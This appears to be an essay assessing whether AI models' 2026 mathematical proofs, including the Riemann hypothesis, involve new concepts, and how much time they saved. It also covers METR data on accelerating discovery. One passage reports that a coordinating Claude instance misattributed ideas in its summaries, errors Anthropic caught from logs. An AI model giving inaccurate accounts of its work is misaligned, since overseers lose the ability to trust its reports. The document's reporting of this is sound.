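The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. An example is

$$F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\; y).$$

Consider the polynomial map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$. The matrix of its partial derivatives has determinant 1 everywhere, so the map never flattens the region around a point. Another polynomial map undoes it by sending $(u, v)$ back to $(u - v^2, v)$. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant.

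In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that the company's Fable model had found a counterexample to this conjecture. The Algorithmic Bridge describes the model as working alone. Such a counterexample is a map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same point. Anyone can confirm one with a computer algebra program by expanding the determinant and substituting the two points.

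Such a short check makes the model's contribution harder to assess, because the formula could have come either from understanding why the conjecture fails or from luck in a long search. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, began trying to understand the result soon after the announcement. If mathematicians find a general reason why such maps exist, they can then ask whether the model's reasoning already contained it.

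The result about the six-dimensional sphere is a better candidate for starting something new. Kakaes explains in *Transformation* that a complex structure on a sphere is a consistent way to label its points with complex numbers, patch by patch. The ordinary two-dimensional sphere has one, and by 1951 mathematicians had ruled one out in every higher even dimension except six. The six-dimensional question stayed open from 1947 until August 2026, when Alpöge announced a complex structure that he had found with Claude. People may have failed to find it earlier partly because an influential 1996 paper asserted that it could not exist.

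The definition of a complex structure is decades old, so the model supplied an object but no new concept. Yet Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois, who has written a clearer version of the argument, expects mathematicians to generalise the construction into a "little bit of a zoo". Mathematicians have often had to invent concepts to classify objects that nobody expected to exist. In this case, any new concepts may come from the people who generalise the construction rather than from the model.

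### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. For real parts of $s$ above 1 it is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s},$$

and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. Its important zeros all lie in the strip where the real part of $s$ is between 0 and 1. If no zero has a real part above some number $\theta$, the count of primes up to $x$ differs from a simple smooth formula by at most about $x^\theta$. According to the Riemann hypothesis, $\theta$ can be 1/2. For $x = 10^{24}$, that allows an error of very roughly $10^{12}$.

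The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only some fixed $\theta$ below 1, but nobody had proved it for any such $\theta$ until October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released a proof for $\theta = 7/8$. That value allows an error of about $10^{21}$ in the same example. Radziwiłł, a specialist who has studied the proof, told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

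Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, summarises how the proof works. It takes one average, formed from the coefficients of a highly symmetric function (the cubic theta function), and estimates it in two ways. The symmetry of the function shows that the average is small. A technique called Poisson summation then rewrites the same average so that its main term contains the reciprocal of a relative of the zeta function. A zero too far to the right would make that reciprocal blow up, which the first estimate rules out. In Liu's notation, setting the two estimates equal gives the boundary

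$$B = \frac{11}{12} - \frac{\ell}{4},$$

where $\ell$ measures how many extra prime factors the argument builds into the average. Without any, the boundary is 11/12. OpenAI's proof uses $\ell = 1/6$, which gives 7/8. Most of the work goes into showing that the remaining terms stay small for that choice.

None of the main tools in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis was new. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed some of them for a different problem in number theory, and Dunn told Georgia Tech that seeing them in this proof was "unexpected" (*Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*). Antipov (2026) reports in *Модель OpenAI нашла лазейку в гипотезе Римана, которую математики упускали годами* that one key ingredient was a formula from 2021 and that researchers had overlooked the combination the model used. In Quanta Magazine, Dunn called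 the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Specialists had long expected that solving this problem would require a new concept, and they were wrong. People who say that superintelligence needs a conceptual breakthrough are making the same kind of judgement, usually with less experience of their problem than number theorists had of the zeta function. One mistaken expectation does not show that all such expectations are mistaken, but it does show that decades of failure by excellent people are weak evidence that a concept is missing.

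Specialists still rate the achievement very highly. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called it AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers told The Straits Times (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026) that a human who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal". Tao called it the biggest advance on the subject in fifty years, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

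Another result shows that the solution to a famous problem isn't always novel. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI announced in September that it can. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI heavily, proved it for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Their proof was a great achievement, but Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it follows one of the approaches experts expected. Alpöge and Buckmaster constructed an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby.

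### The local smoothing conjecture

A circular ripple that runs inward piles up at the centre for a moment and then spreads out again, so a wave can be very rough at a single instant but does not stay that way. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, states how much smoother a wave must be on average over a period of time than at a single instant.

OpenAI's models proved the conjecture on October 18, 2026, and translated the proof into Lean the next day. The company published both versions on October 26. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, is about how little room a needle needs to turn in all directions. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025.

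People chose this problem and worked out that it implies the others, so its importance comes from human understanding of how problems in the field relate. It is harder to tell whether the proof contains a new idea. The proof existed in Lean before outside specialists had seen it, and the Lean version does not show whether a technique is new or one that analysts have used for thirty years. Specialists will have to determine that, as they did for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, where they took about two weeks to work out roughly where the ideas came from.

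### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the functions that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. The release consisted of Lean code and a four-page note, with no paper. Within a day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

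The idea behind it, as far as anyone can tell, comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the problem, about counting solutions to equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over. A nonzero polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it vanishes $M$ times at each of $N$ solutions, then

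$$N M \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{M}.$$

A larger multiplicity $M$ gives a better bound. Mathematicians could not transfer this to the primes because multiplicity depends on derivatives, and nobody knew how to usefully differentiate a whole number.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. These are operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both well known, but a working substitute for multiplicity among the whole numbers sounds like a concept that mathematicians lacked. It is the best candidate for a new concept among all these results.

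Nobody can yet confirm that. The code has about 17 million lines, no comments, and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A prose version, which Alpöge drafted with Claude and chose not to publish, ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 25 pages a working day would take one person about forty years. Alpöge writes that he has not mastered large parts of the argument himself. Specialists who read his note could not make sense of it, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean proof was the only reason to take it seriously. Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern number theory, including the Langlands program, which links number theory and symmetry.

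Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. If the simplified proof still depends on the substitute for multiplicity, and the substitute proves useful elsewhere, Claude will have contributed a new concept. If the substitute turns out to be an idea from the literature in another form, the proof will be another surprising synthesis, on a much larger scale.

### How much the human guide contributed

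According to Quanta Magazine, the Riemann proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account at length. Alpöge says he planned to combine two quite different ideas that were present in a simpler "toy" setting, then found the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him, with tens of suggestions as striking as the one about the chain.

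On this account, a person chose the direction and a model supplied much of what was needed to follow it. Choosing the direction and finding a replacement for multiplicity are both conceptual work by any definition. The person and the model therefore both seem to have contributed ideas, which fits poorly with the picture in which people have the ideas and models do the calculations.

The account is limited as evidence because Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and is describing a six-week collaboration from memory and notes. The timeline in his note also starts on October 6 with OpenAI's announcement of a result related to Stepanov's method, so an idea from OpenAI's model may have helped start the work with Claude.

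A model achieved an earlier result with less expert help. In August 2026, a research version of Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which Anthropic describes as extending mathematicians' ideas in surprising ways. The model's user, Jarred Sumner, is not a mathematician. According to Anthropic, he told it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. The model first tried 650 ideas, and eventually reached the new bound while trying and failing to prove the whole hypothesis.

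Anthropic also had the logs of this work examined. One instance of Claude acted as coordinator for 54 hours and did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote briefs for other instances, two of which supplied the core ideas. In each brief, it required a test on a function for which the Riemann hypothesis is false, since an argument that also "proved" the hypothesis there had to contain a mistake. Anthropic found two misattributions in the coordinator's later summaries and corrected them from the logs. A similar study of the Riemann proof would be better evidence of who thought of what than anyone's recollection.

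A model can evidently choose its own mathematical direction and reach an important result, but this doesn't show whether it could have proved the full Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. Anthropic could test that by giving the same model, with no knowledge of the announcement, to several people who know less number theory than Alpöge and having them start from what was public on October 6.

### Two readings of the same proofs

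Put side by side, the answers show where the evidence is good and where it is missing:

| Result | Ingredients known? | Combination expected? | New concept? | Who steered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's constructions | Yes | Mostly untried | No | People wrote the scoring programs |
| Unit distance | Yes | No | None reported | Apparently nobody after the query |
| Jacobian conjecture | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The model reportedly worked alone |
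| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Yes | No | No | OpenAI credits its whole staff |
| Local smoothing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | Many of them | No | Possibly | Alpöge, until late in the work |

On one view, combining known ideas to settle the hardest problems counts as the insight that matters. The unit distance and quasi-Riemann proofs make the kind of connection that Patel found missing in 2023, and the people who knew the facts best had been unable to find these proofs. Mathematicians do not hold each other to a stricter standard, as Kontorovich's mention of the Fields Medal shows. When a problem needs techniques from several specialities, as in Yuen's case, a system that has read the work in all of them has an advantage that human talent does not remove.

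This reading also fits some of the history of AI. Researchers had already used attention inside older translation networks when "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and showed that attention worked without those networks' recurrent layers. A model that can find surprising combinations might find an advance of that size.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, points out in Mowshowitz's article that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for. It was therefore not chosen because models succeeded on it. This weakens a sceptic's possible reply that models have been tried on a great many famous problems and have solved those that happened to be solvable by recombining existing ideas.

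On the other reading, solving a stated problem whose solution is easy to check is different from creating concepts, much as Benson-Tilsen argued before these results existed. People stated every conjecture in the table between 1859 and 1991, precisely enough for a computer to verify a solution. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is now on the verge of being "solved", as many have said of chess and Go. The analogy fits theorem proving well but the rest of mathematics poorly, because mathematicians add new definitions all the time, whereas chess players cannot add a new piece when the game gets stuck.

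Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, likewise warns against a narrow view of what mathematicians do. He opens with the philosopher Howard Stein's remark that mathematics went through a "second birth" in the nineteenth century. Much of that rebirth consisted of concepts, such as groups, sets and abstract number systems, that changed which questions mathematicians could ask, and nothing in the table is on that scale.

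The history supports the second reading less clearly than it seems to, though. Évariste Galois came to groups while working out which equations have solutions in terms of roots. Ernst Kummer introduced his "ideal numbers" to repair a failure of unique factorisation that blocked progress on existing problems. Both were working on questions that other people had posed. If hard problems force human mathematicians to invent concepts, they could force models to do so too, and 17 million lines of code could easily contain inventions nobody has noticed.

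Tao (2026) has raised a related worry about famous problems. In September, days before the first announcement, he wrote that a theorem about Navier–Stokes would hardly change weather forecasting. He valued the problem for setting the stage for the field's next round of progress, and feared that an AI solution might spoil it for that purpose. He was distinguishing the answer to a problem from the understanding that people usually gain while finding it. Models can now supply answers to very hard problems without that understanding, so for the first time mathematicians have to look for the two separately.

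The first reading seems right that, in these proofs, "mere recombination" is no longer a minor ability. The second is right that the proofs do not show models founding new theories. How much that matters for superintelligence depends on the kind of idea AI research needs. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. But testing a new architecture takes far more compute than running a proof checker, so models could make far fewer attempts.

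### What would show that a model had created a concept

The clearest evidence of a new idea would be mathematicians using a model's concepts in their own theories, which is what Benson-Tilsen asked for. The follow-ups to the quasi-Riemann proof come closest so far, and they differ in how much of that proof's idea they use.

*A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn–Newman constant*, a paper from October, uses only the conclusion of OpenAI's proof. It assumes the boundary 7/8 and derives a bound on another quantity, so its result would hold even if the proof were wrong, as long as the boundary is correct. Liu goes further by adjusting the method's parameters, which lowers the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.874957. Liu also proves that this is the best possible value with the given set of estimates, so lowering it further with this method would require stronger ones.

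Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb{Q}(i)$*, makes the most demanding use of the idea. OpenAI's argument relied on structure unique to one number system. Ji replaces that system with the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are integers. He also replaces the cubic sums with quartic ones. Making these changes requires working out which parts of the argument are essential. The resulting boundary, 599/600, is much weaker, but the proof is shorter and easier to read. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke $L$-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists several other follow-ups from the same month, including one from the company Axiom Math on a broader family of zeta functions.

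Within weeks, mathematicians have adopted a method that a model found. The method combines existing tools, and none of these papers is built around a new definition from the model. The speed is also less impressive than it would once have been, because other models did part of the follow-up work. Liu acknowledges help from OpenAI's Codex in searching for better bounds and from Claude in auditing them.

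The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis offers another place to look. Suppose a definition takes $d$ lines to state and develop, $k$ later proofs use it, and each is $s$ lines shorter as a result. The definition then saves

$$ks - d$$

lines in total. With $d = 200$, $k = 300$ and $s = 5$, the saving is 1,300 lines. A program could estimate this for every definition in the archive that is absent from Lean's standard library, and specialists could read the top hundred instead of 17 million lines. Most would probably be bookkeeping, since a definition that merely packages a common set of assumptions also saves many lines. A useful concept should shorten proofs of other theorems too, which the same program could test on the rest of the library.

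Even if a search finds a new concept in a proof, it may be unclear whether the model or a mathematician came up with it. People are now rewriting these proofs in a form that others can learn from, as Engel did for the six-sphere and Ji for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Vague patterns often get names and definitions during this rewriting. If a concept first appears in a mathematician's rewritten version, the model may have used it implicitly, or the mathematician may have invented it to make sense of what the model did. We could tell which only from the model's logs from before the rewriting, and companies have published such logs for very few results.

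## Deciding whether a discovery would have been made anyway

Even if a model invented a concept, it sped up its field only by the extra time people would have taken to find it themselves. If a mathematician would have had the same insight a year later, the model saved a year, however original the insight was. Researchers can estimate this delay for a single discovery or look for a change of pace in a whole field.

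### Time saved

Suppose a field needs one idea and then ten years of further work to reach a goal, and a model finds the idea today. If someone would otherwise have found it in a year, the field reaches the goal in ten years instead of eleven, or 1.1 times as fast. If nobody would have found it for twenty years, the field takes ten years instead of thirty, or three times as fast.

The saving can be smaller than the lead, because the later work may also need something else, such as chips fast enough for the experiments. If the idea arrives at time $T_I$, the other requirement at $T_O$, and the remaining work takes $R$ years, then

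$$T_{\text{goal}} = \max(T_I, T_O) + R.$$

If the chips are eight years away, an idea that arrives twenty years early moves the goal from year 30 to year 18, saving twelve years. An idea that arrives one year early saves nothing, because the field would still have been waiting for the chips.

Small leads can add up, though. In 2024 John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, started a LessWrong discussion called *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*. One reader imagined a science with one important discovery a year, each depending on the one before and worth $1 billion a year from then on. Someone who makes one a year early also brings forward all the later ones, so the world is $1 billion a year richer for as long as the pattern lasts. In such a sequence, twenty leads of one year save as much time as one lead of twenty years. A model could therefore speed up conceptual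 research a lot without having an idea that nobody else was close to.

The lead counts only from when people start using the idea. Gregor Mendel found the laws of inheritance decades before anyone else, but other biologists neglected them until several scientists had found them too, so he probably saved the field very little time. Something similar could happen with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true and had already explored its consequences in hundreds of papers and books. The proof can therefore mostly add ideas, and Aaronson (2026) expects in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that people will probably need years to extract them. If that takes five years, and people would otherwise have published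 a readable proof in twenty, the lead is fifteen years.

### Rivals, years of effort and new tools

When two people make the same discovery independently, the time between the two discoveries shows roughly how much time the first one saved. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases, including calculus and natural selection, and argued that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that multiple discovery is normal. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if the others hadn't stopped work when they learned of the first discovery.

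A simple model shows how much rivals matter. Suppose $n$ groups work on a problem and each finds the answer at a constant rate of $h$ per year. Without the winner, the expected further wait is

$$\frac{1}{(n-1)h}.$$

Suppose a single group would need twenty years on average to make a discovery. The winner then saves the field about 2.2 years if ten groups are competing, or twenty years if only two are. The discovery of DNA's structure is an example of a close race. A reader in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* notes that James Watson and Francis Crick thought their competitors were months, perhaps a year, behind.

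The absence of a known rival is weaker evidence, for Merton's reason. Better evidence would be a lost discovery that people valued as soon as they found it again. Évariste Galois's work on groups comes close. He died in 1832, his work appeared in 1846, and apparently nobody published anything equivalent in between, which would put him at least fourteen years ahead. But the reader who suggested Galois got this history from Claude, and another reader found lists of candidates from language models "quite unreliable".

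People also disagree about famous cases. Wentworth offered special relativity as an example of a discovery nobody else was close to, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics without understanding what it meant. Another reader quoted Einstein's view that the theory was "ripe for discovery in 1905". General relativity is a better example. Only Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert came close to it, arguably because they were following Einstein's work.

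Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that Alexander applied to new paradigms, also gives a rough estimate of how likely people are to solve a problem without AI, based on how long it has been open. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so by this rule people without AI would have about a 6% chance of proving it within the next ten.

A problem's age in calendar years is misleading when few people have worked on it, as with many Erdős problems. If researchers have put $E$ person-years into a problem and now put in $e$ person-years per year, the same rule gives a median wait of $E/e$ years. For example, if a problem has received two person-years of work, the rule gives one person working on it full time an even chance of solving it within two years.

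A new tool shortens a discovery's lead because other people can use it too. Wentworth's case for Louis Pasteur is that microscopes had existed for two centuries before he put together the germ theory of disease. The quasi-Riemann proof, by contrast, uses a formula from 2021, so nobody had more than about five years to find that combination. Its lead could therefore be much shorter than the age of the problem suggests.

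Our estimate of how much time a model saved also depends on what we compare with. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, Alpöge and Buckmaster were working on a rival proof with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI's model may have saved only weeks compared with a world that still had Claude. To find out whether language models speed up research, we have to compare with a world without them. Two models trained on much the same text are also less independent than two people who have never met.

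### The rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis

There was also a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and this one used no AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Vakil released Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Masullo had worked on it for about twelve years, and his former supervisor at Stanford, Brian Conrad, had been reading it closely for months. They had planned to spend about another year polishing and checking it before the announcement. If the draft had been correct and complete, Claude's lead on the theorem would have been about a year.

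财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis in which the part meant to deliver the final conclusion held only placeholder text. Within about eight hours, mathematicians reading it with the help of AI had reported problems. They later listed a key calculation that may be wrong and an inference that fails. Masullo maintains that the mathematics is finished and that what remains is mainly writing, though he knew the text contained many errors. Conrad says the draft is under major revision.

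Even an unfinished rival proof can change the estimate of Claude's lead a lot. Suppose Masullo's approach would have led to a finished proof in two years if it worked, and people would otherwise have needed thirty. If the approach had a 10% chance of working, Claude's expected lead is about 27 years. With a 50% chance, it is 16 years. Specialists who can judge the approach therefore have better evidence about the lead than anyone who extrapolates from the age of the problem.

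The draft as it stood on November 20 will remain the best evidence of what Masullo would have achieved alone, because anyone who repairs it now can use AI and consult Alpöge's Lean code. Even a correct version would show only that people would soon have proved the theorem. Masullo's approach might never have led to Claude's substitute for multiplicity, and people might have taken much longer to find that idea.

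Forecasts can also be used to estimate how much time AI saved. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, which suggests 24 years saved. But Tao was guessing when AI would help prove the hypothesis, not when people would have proved it without AI.

### Looking for a change of slope

The second method plots discoveries over time and checks whether the line gets steeper once people have good models, instead of judging discoveries one by one. This captures help from AI that nobody disclosed, but it can't separate the effect of better models from that of more money or more people.

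In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery and highlighted January 2026 as the month when AI's effects might start to show. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes are likely to remain.

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. The last column below scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

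| Project | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

The broader databases showed the same trend. By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database had as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025, and Google's open-source database had significantly more. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck recorded only 10% more exploited vulnerabilities than in the preceding six months, while known vulnerabilities rose 45%. That gap may narrow, because exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

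AI's share of the discoveries is harder to establish. Cunningham and Rush could link 15 of the 36 curl vulnerabilities to AI, but for 14 of them the credit only names an employer that works in AI security. They could link 1.3% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities to AI. Because much of AI's help may go uncredited, a change in the trend is useful evidence. But finding a known type of flaw in existing code is mostly routine research, and the results are fairly easy to check, so this acceleration is weak evidence about the supply of ideas.

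### The mathematics count and what has overtaken it

METR thought that mathematics had probably accelerated but found this hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers on arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025, but counting papers doesn't measure discoveries. The number of Erdős problems recorded as solved also rose in 2024, before the wave of AI solutions, and METR has no good explanation for that. The dates of these solutions are unreliable too, because Bloom's archive records when he updated a problem's status rather than when someone solved it.

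METR therefore turned to lists of problems that people had drawn up in advance:

- **Ben Green's 100 problems:** 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In 2026, AI contributed a solution to Problem 44 and half of Problem 100, and Ma, Tang and Xu solved Problem 90.
- **Steve Smale's 18 problems from 1998:** five solved, including the Jacobian conjecture with AI.
- **The Open Problems Project, 78 problems in computational geometry:** 17 solved, 13 of them by 2010, and none credited to AI.
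- **David Hilbert's problems and the seven Millennium problems:** too few solutions to show a trend.

The last of these entries went out of date fastest. In August, the Poincaré conjecture was the only Millennium problem that had been solved. Solutions to Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis followed within about three months. Both are also on Smale's list, which now has three problems solved with AI in one year.

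If Millennium Prize Problems were still being solved at the old rate of one in about 26 years, the chance of two being solved in three months would be roughly 1 in 20,000. That rate comes from a single event, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would be only about 1 in 230. METR's cautious conclusion about mathematics now looks too weak. The change also surprised skilled forecasters. Williams reports that they had put the chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year at only 10%.

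Counting other results has become harder. Williams puts OpenAI's October release at 706 significant results, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives 377, following Quanta Magazine. Huiberts counted 372. The latest entry in the series can differ by a factor of two depending on what counts as one result, so the series can't show a small change in slope.

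### Seven series without a clear change

METR also collected seven series on the efficiency of algorithms, and none showed a clear acceleration.

| Series | Progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **nanoGPT:** time to train a small language model to a set loss | About 700-fold since 2019, with regular records since September 2025 | Five contributions, a fairly small share of the total |
| **CIFAR-10:** time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | Record of 2.59 seconds before AI's contribution | A record about 23% faster |
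| **Stockfish:** strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One patch that made it 0.6% faster |
| **Matrix multiplication exponent** | 2.3755 in 1990, 2.3713 in 2024 | Nothing |
| **Gurobi:** speed of a commercial optimisation program | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | Nothing announced |
| **MIPLIB:** best solutions to a public set of optimisation problems | Largest waves in late 2019 and early 2020 | Nothing stated |
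| **Hutter Prize:** compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | Nothing |

The matrix multiplication exponent is the number $\omega$ for which multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes roughly $n^\omega$ operations when $n$ is very large. AI systems such as AlphaEvolve have improved methods for particular matrix sizes, but people proved every improvement to the exponent.

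Several of these series could not have shown an acceleration by August. Gurobi releases a version once a year and had no figure for 2026. The exponent improved six times in the fourteen years after 2010. Even if AI had doubled that rate in January, the chance of no improvement by mid-August would still have been about 60%. NanoGPT and Stockfish are better evidence because they change often. The nanoGPT result is the hardest to interpret, because METR thinks unattributed AI use could have caused some of the steady progress since late 2025.

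### Why some fields sped up more

METR suggests four explanations for the differences:

- People spend more on AI in some fields. In April, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
- Some problems suit language models better, because of how companies train them or because of the problems themselves.
- AI laboratories keep their discoveries secret.
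- Some fields have better records, and poor records flatten any acceleration.

Secrecy is a plausible explanation in AI research. OpenAI has announced that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make text generation over 15% more efficient, and Google has announced AlphaEvolve's faster kernels, so the laboratories probably have other gains they haven't announced. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, so outsiders can't use its full abilities on a contest like nanoGPT. But no AI laboratory has an obvious reason to hide a better chess program, and progress on Stockfish didn't speed up either. Low spending or a poor fit with the models must explain at least that case.

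Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a different explanation. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower ones. If $\lambda$ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, and $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, who find apples at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$, then the share left on the tree is

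$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

Spending more on agents does not remove the second term. Suppose that agents can reach 30% of the apples and that people alone would pick 10% of the remaining apples each year. The agents can then save at most about 3.6 years of human work. On a graph, progress would jump once and then return to its old slope. Running a second copy of the same agent adds almost nothing, because it can reach only the same apples.

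This fits nanoGPT fairly well. The two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty measured improved the record by about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024, improved it by 21%. But a new generation of language models raises $\lambda$, and frequent releases could make many small jumps look like a steeper slope. A low apple is defined in the model as whatever agents can reach, so the model can't be used to predict which problems agents will solve next. In March Tao described AI as solving the easiest Erdős problems, and eight months later AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

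METR promised a follow-up relating its data to this model and to other theories, but its *Notes*, whose newest entry is from November 16, don't list one.

### What a short prompt leaves out

A model that makes a discovery from only a generic request seems to deserve most of the credit. METR collected several such cases. Anthropic asked its model Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in a program, using a one-paragraph prompt that contained no special expertise. Engineers without formal security training left it running overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. Hiverge, the company that set the CIFAR-10 record, said that domain expertise was "no longer a prerequisite for breakthrough results". Sumner's request about the Riemann hypothesis was also general, though Alpöge guided Claude to the full proof. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according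 to Torres.

But a prompt may not show all the human help behind a result. METR points out that experts may also have chosen the problem, helped train the model or checked the answer.

Choosing which listed problems to attempt matters less as attempts get cheaper. Tao estimated that about 600 Erdős problems remained open in March. OpenAI reported a cost of up to roughly $2,000 for each of its ten solved problems. At that price, someone could try all 600 for $1.2 million without knowing which were promising, though the total would be higher if hard problems need more attempts. But an agent that works through the list still relies on an expert's judgement, because Erdős had already decided which questions were interesting and stated them precisely.

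An experiment could measure how much such choices contribute. Specialists and laypeople would each choose problems and write prompts for the same model. Each group would also write prompts for the other group's problems, to separate the effect of wording from the effect of problem choice. The experiment should also compare how many of each group's solutions other researchers later use, since laypeople might choose problems that are easy to solve but that nobody needs solved. It couldn't remove the effect of the expertise that went into training the model, because both groups would use the same one.

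In software, people who had no part in the search often have to do the checking. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* wrote that curl was receiving about ten vulnerability reports a day. Stenberg, who leads the project, spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them, and ended it with thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities. He also suspects that some people who submit code from an agent don't understand it. They may be able to manage without expertise only because the maintainers supply it.

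This checking can slow a project down even as discoveries speed up. *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (Haas, 2026) compares work on PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, from April to late September 2025 with the same period in 2026. The number of changes that developers applied to both the main version and the coming release rose by more than 60%, mainly because people had used language models to find more bugs. The number that went only into the main version fell slightly. Developers also withdrew three large features late in testing, and the release missed the September-to-October window that the project had met for a decade.

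## Estimating how much progress in AI has come from new ideas

Even if language models speed up conceptual research, this brings superintelligence closer only to the extent that a lack of new ideas limits AI progress. Past progress offers some evidence of how much it does. Compute multipliers, also called compute-equivalent gains, express the contribution of new ideas in terms of compute, so it can be compared with the contribution of hardware. Multiplying the gain by the compute a developer actually used gives the "effective compute".

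If compute grows by a factor of $c$ each year and better methods multiply its effect by $a$, the methods' share of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\frac{\ln a}{\ln a + \ln c}.$$

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, $c$ has been about 5 for the largest models and $a$ between 2 and 6, which gives methods a share of 30% to 53%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess for $a$ of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. With $c$ still at 5, the share is 59%, with a range of 30% to 71%. Ho had found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that methods mattered less than compute over the preceding decade. Eli guesses in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* that methods supply about 55% of progress.

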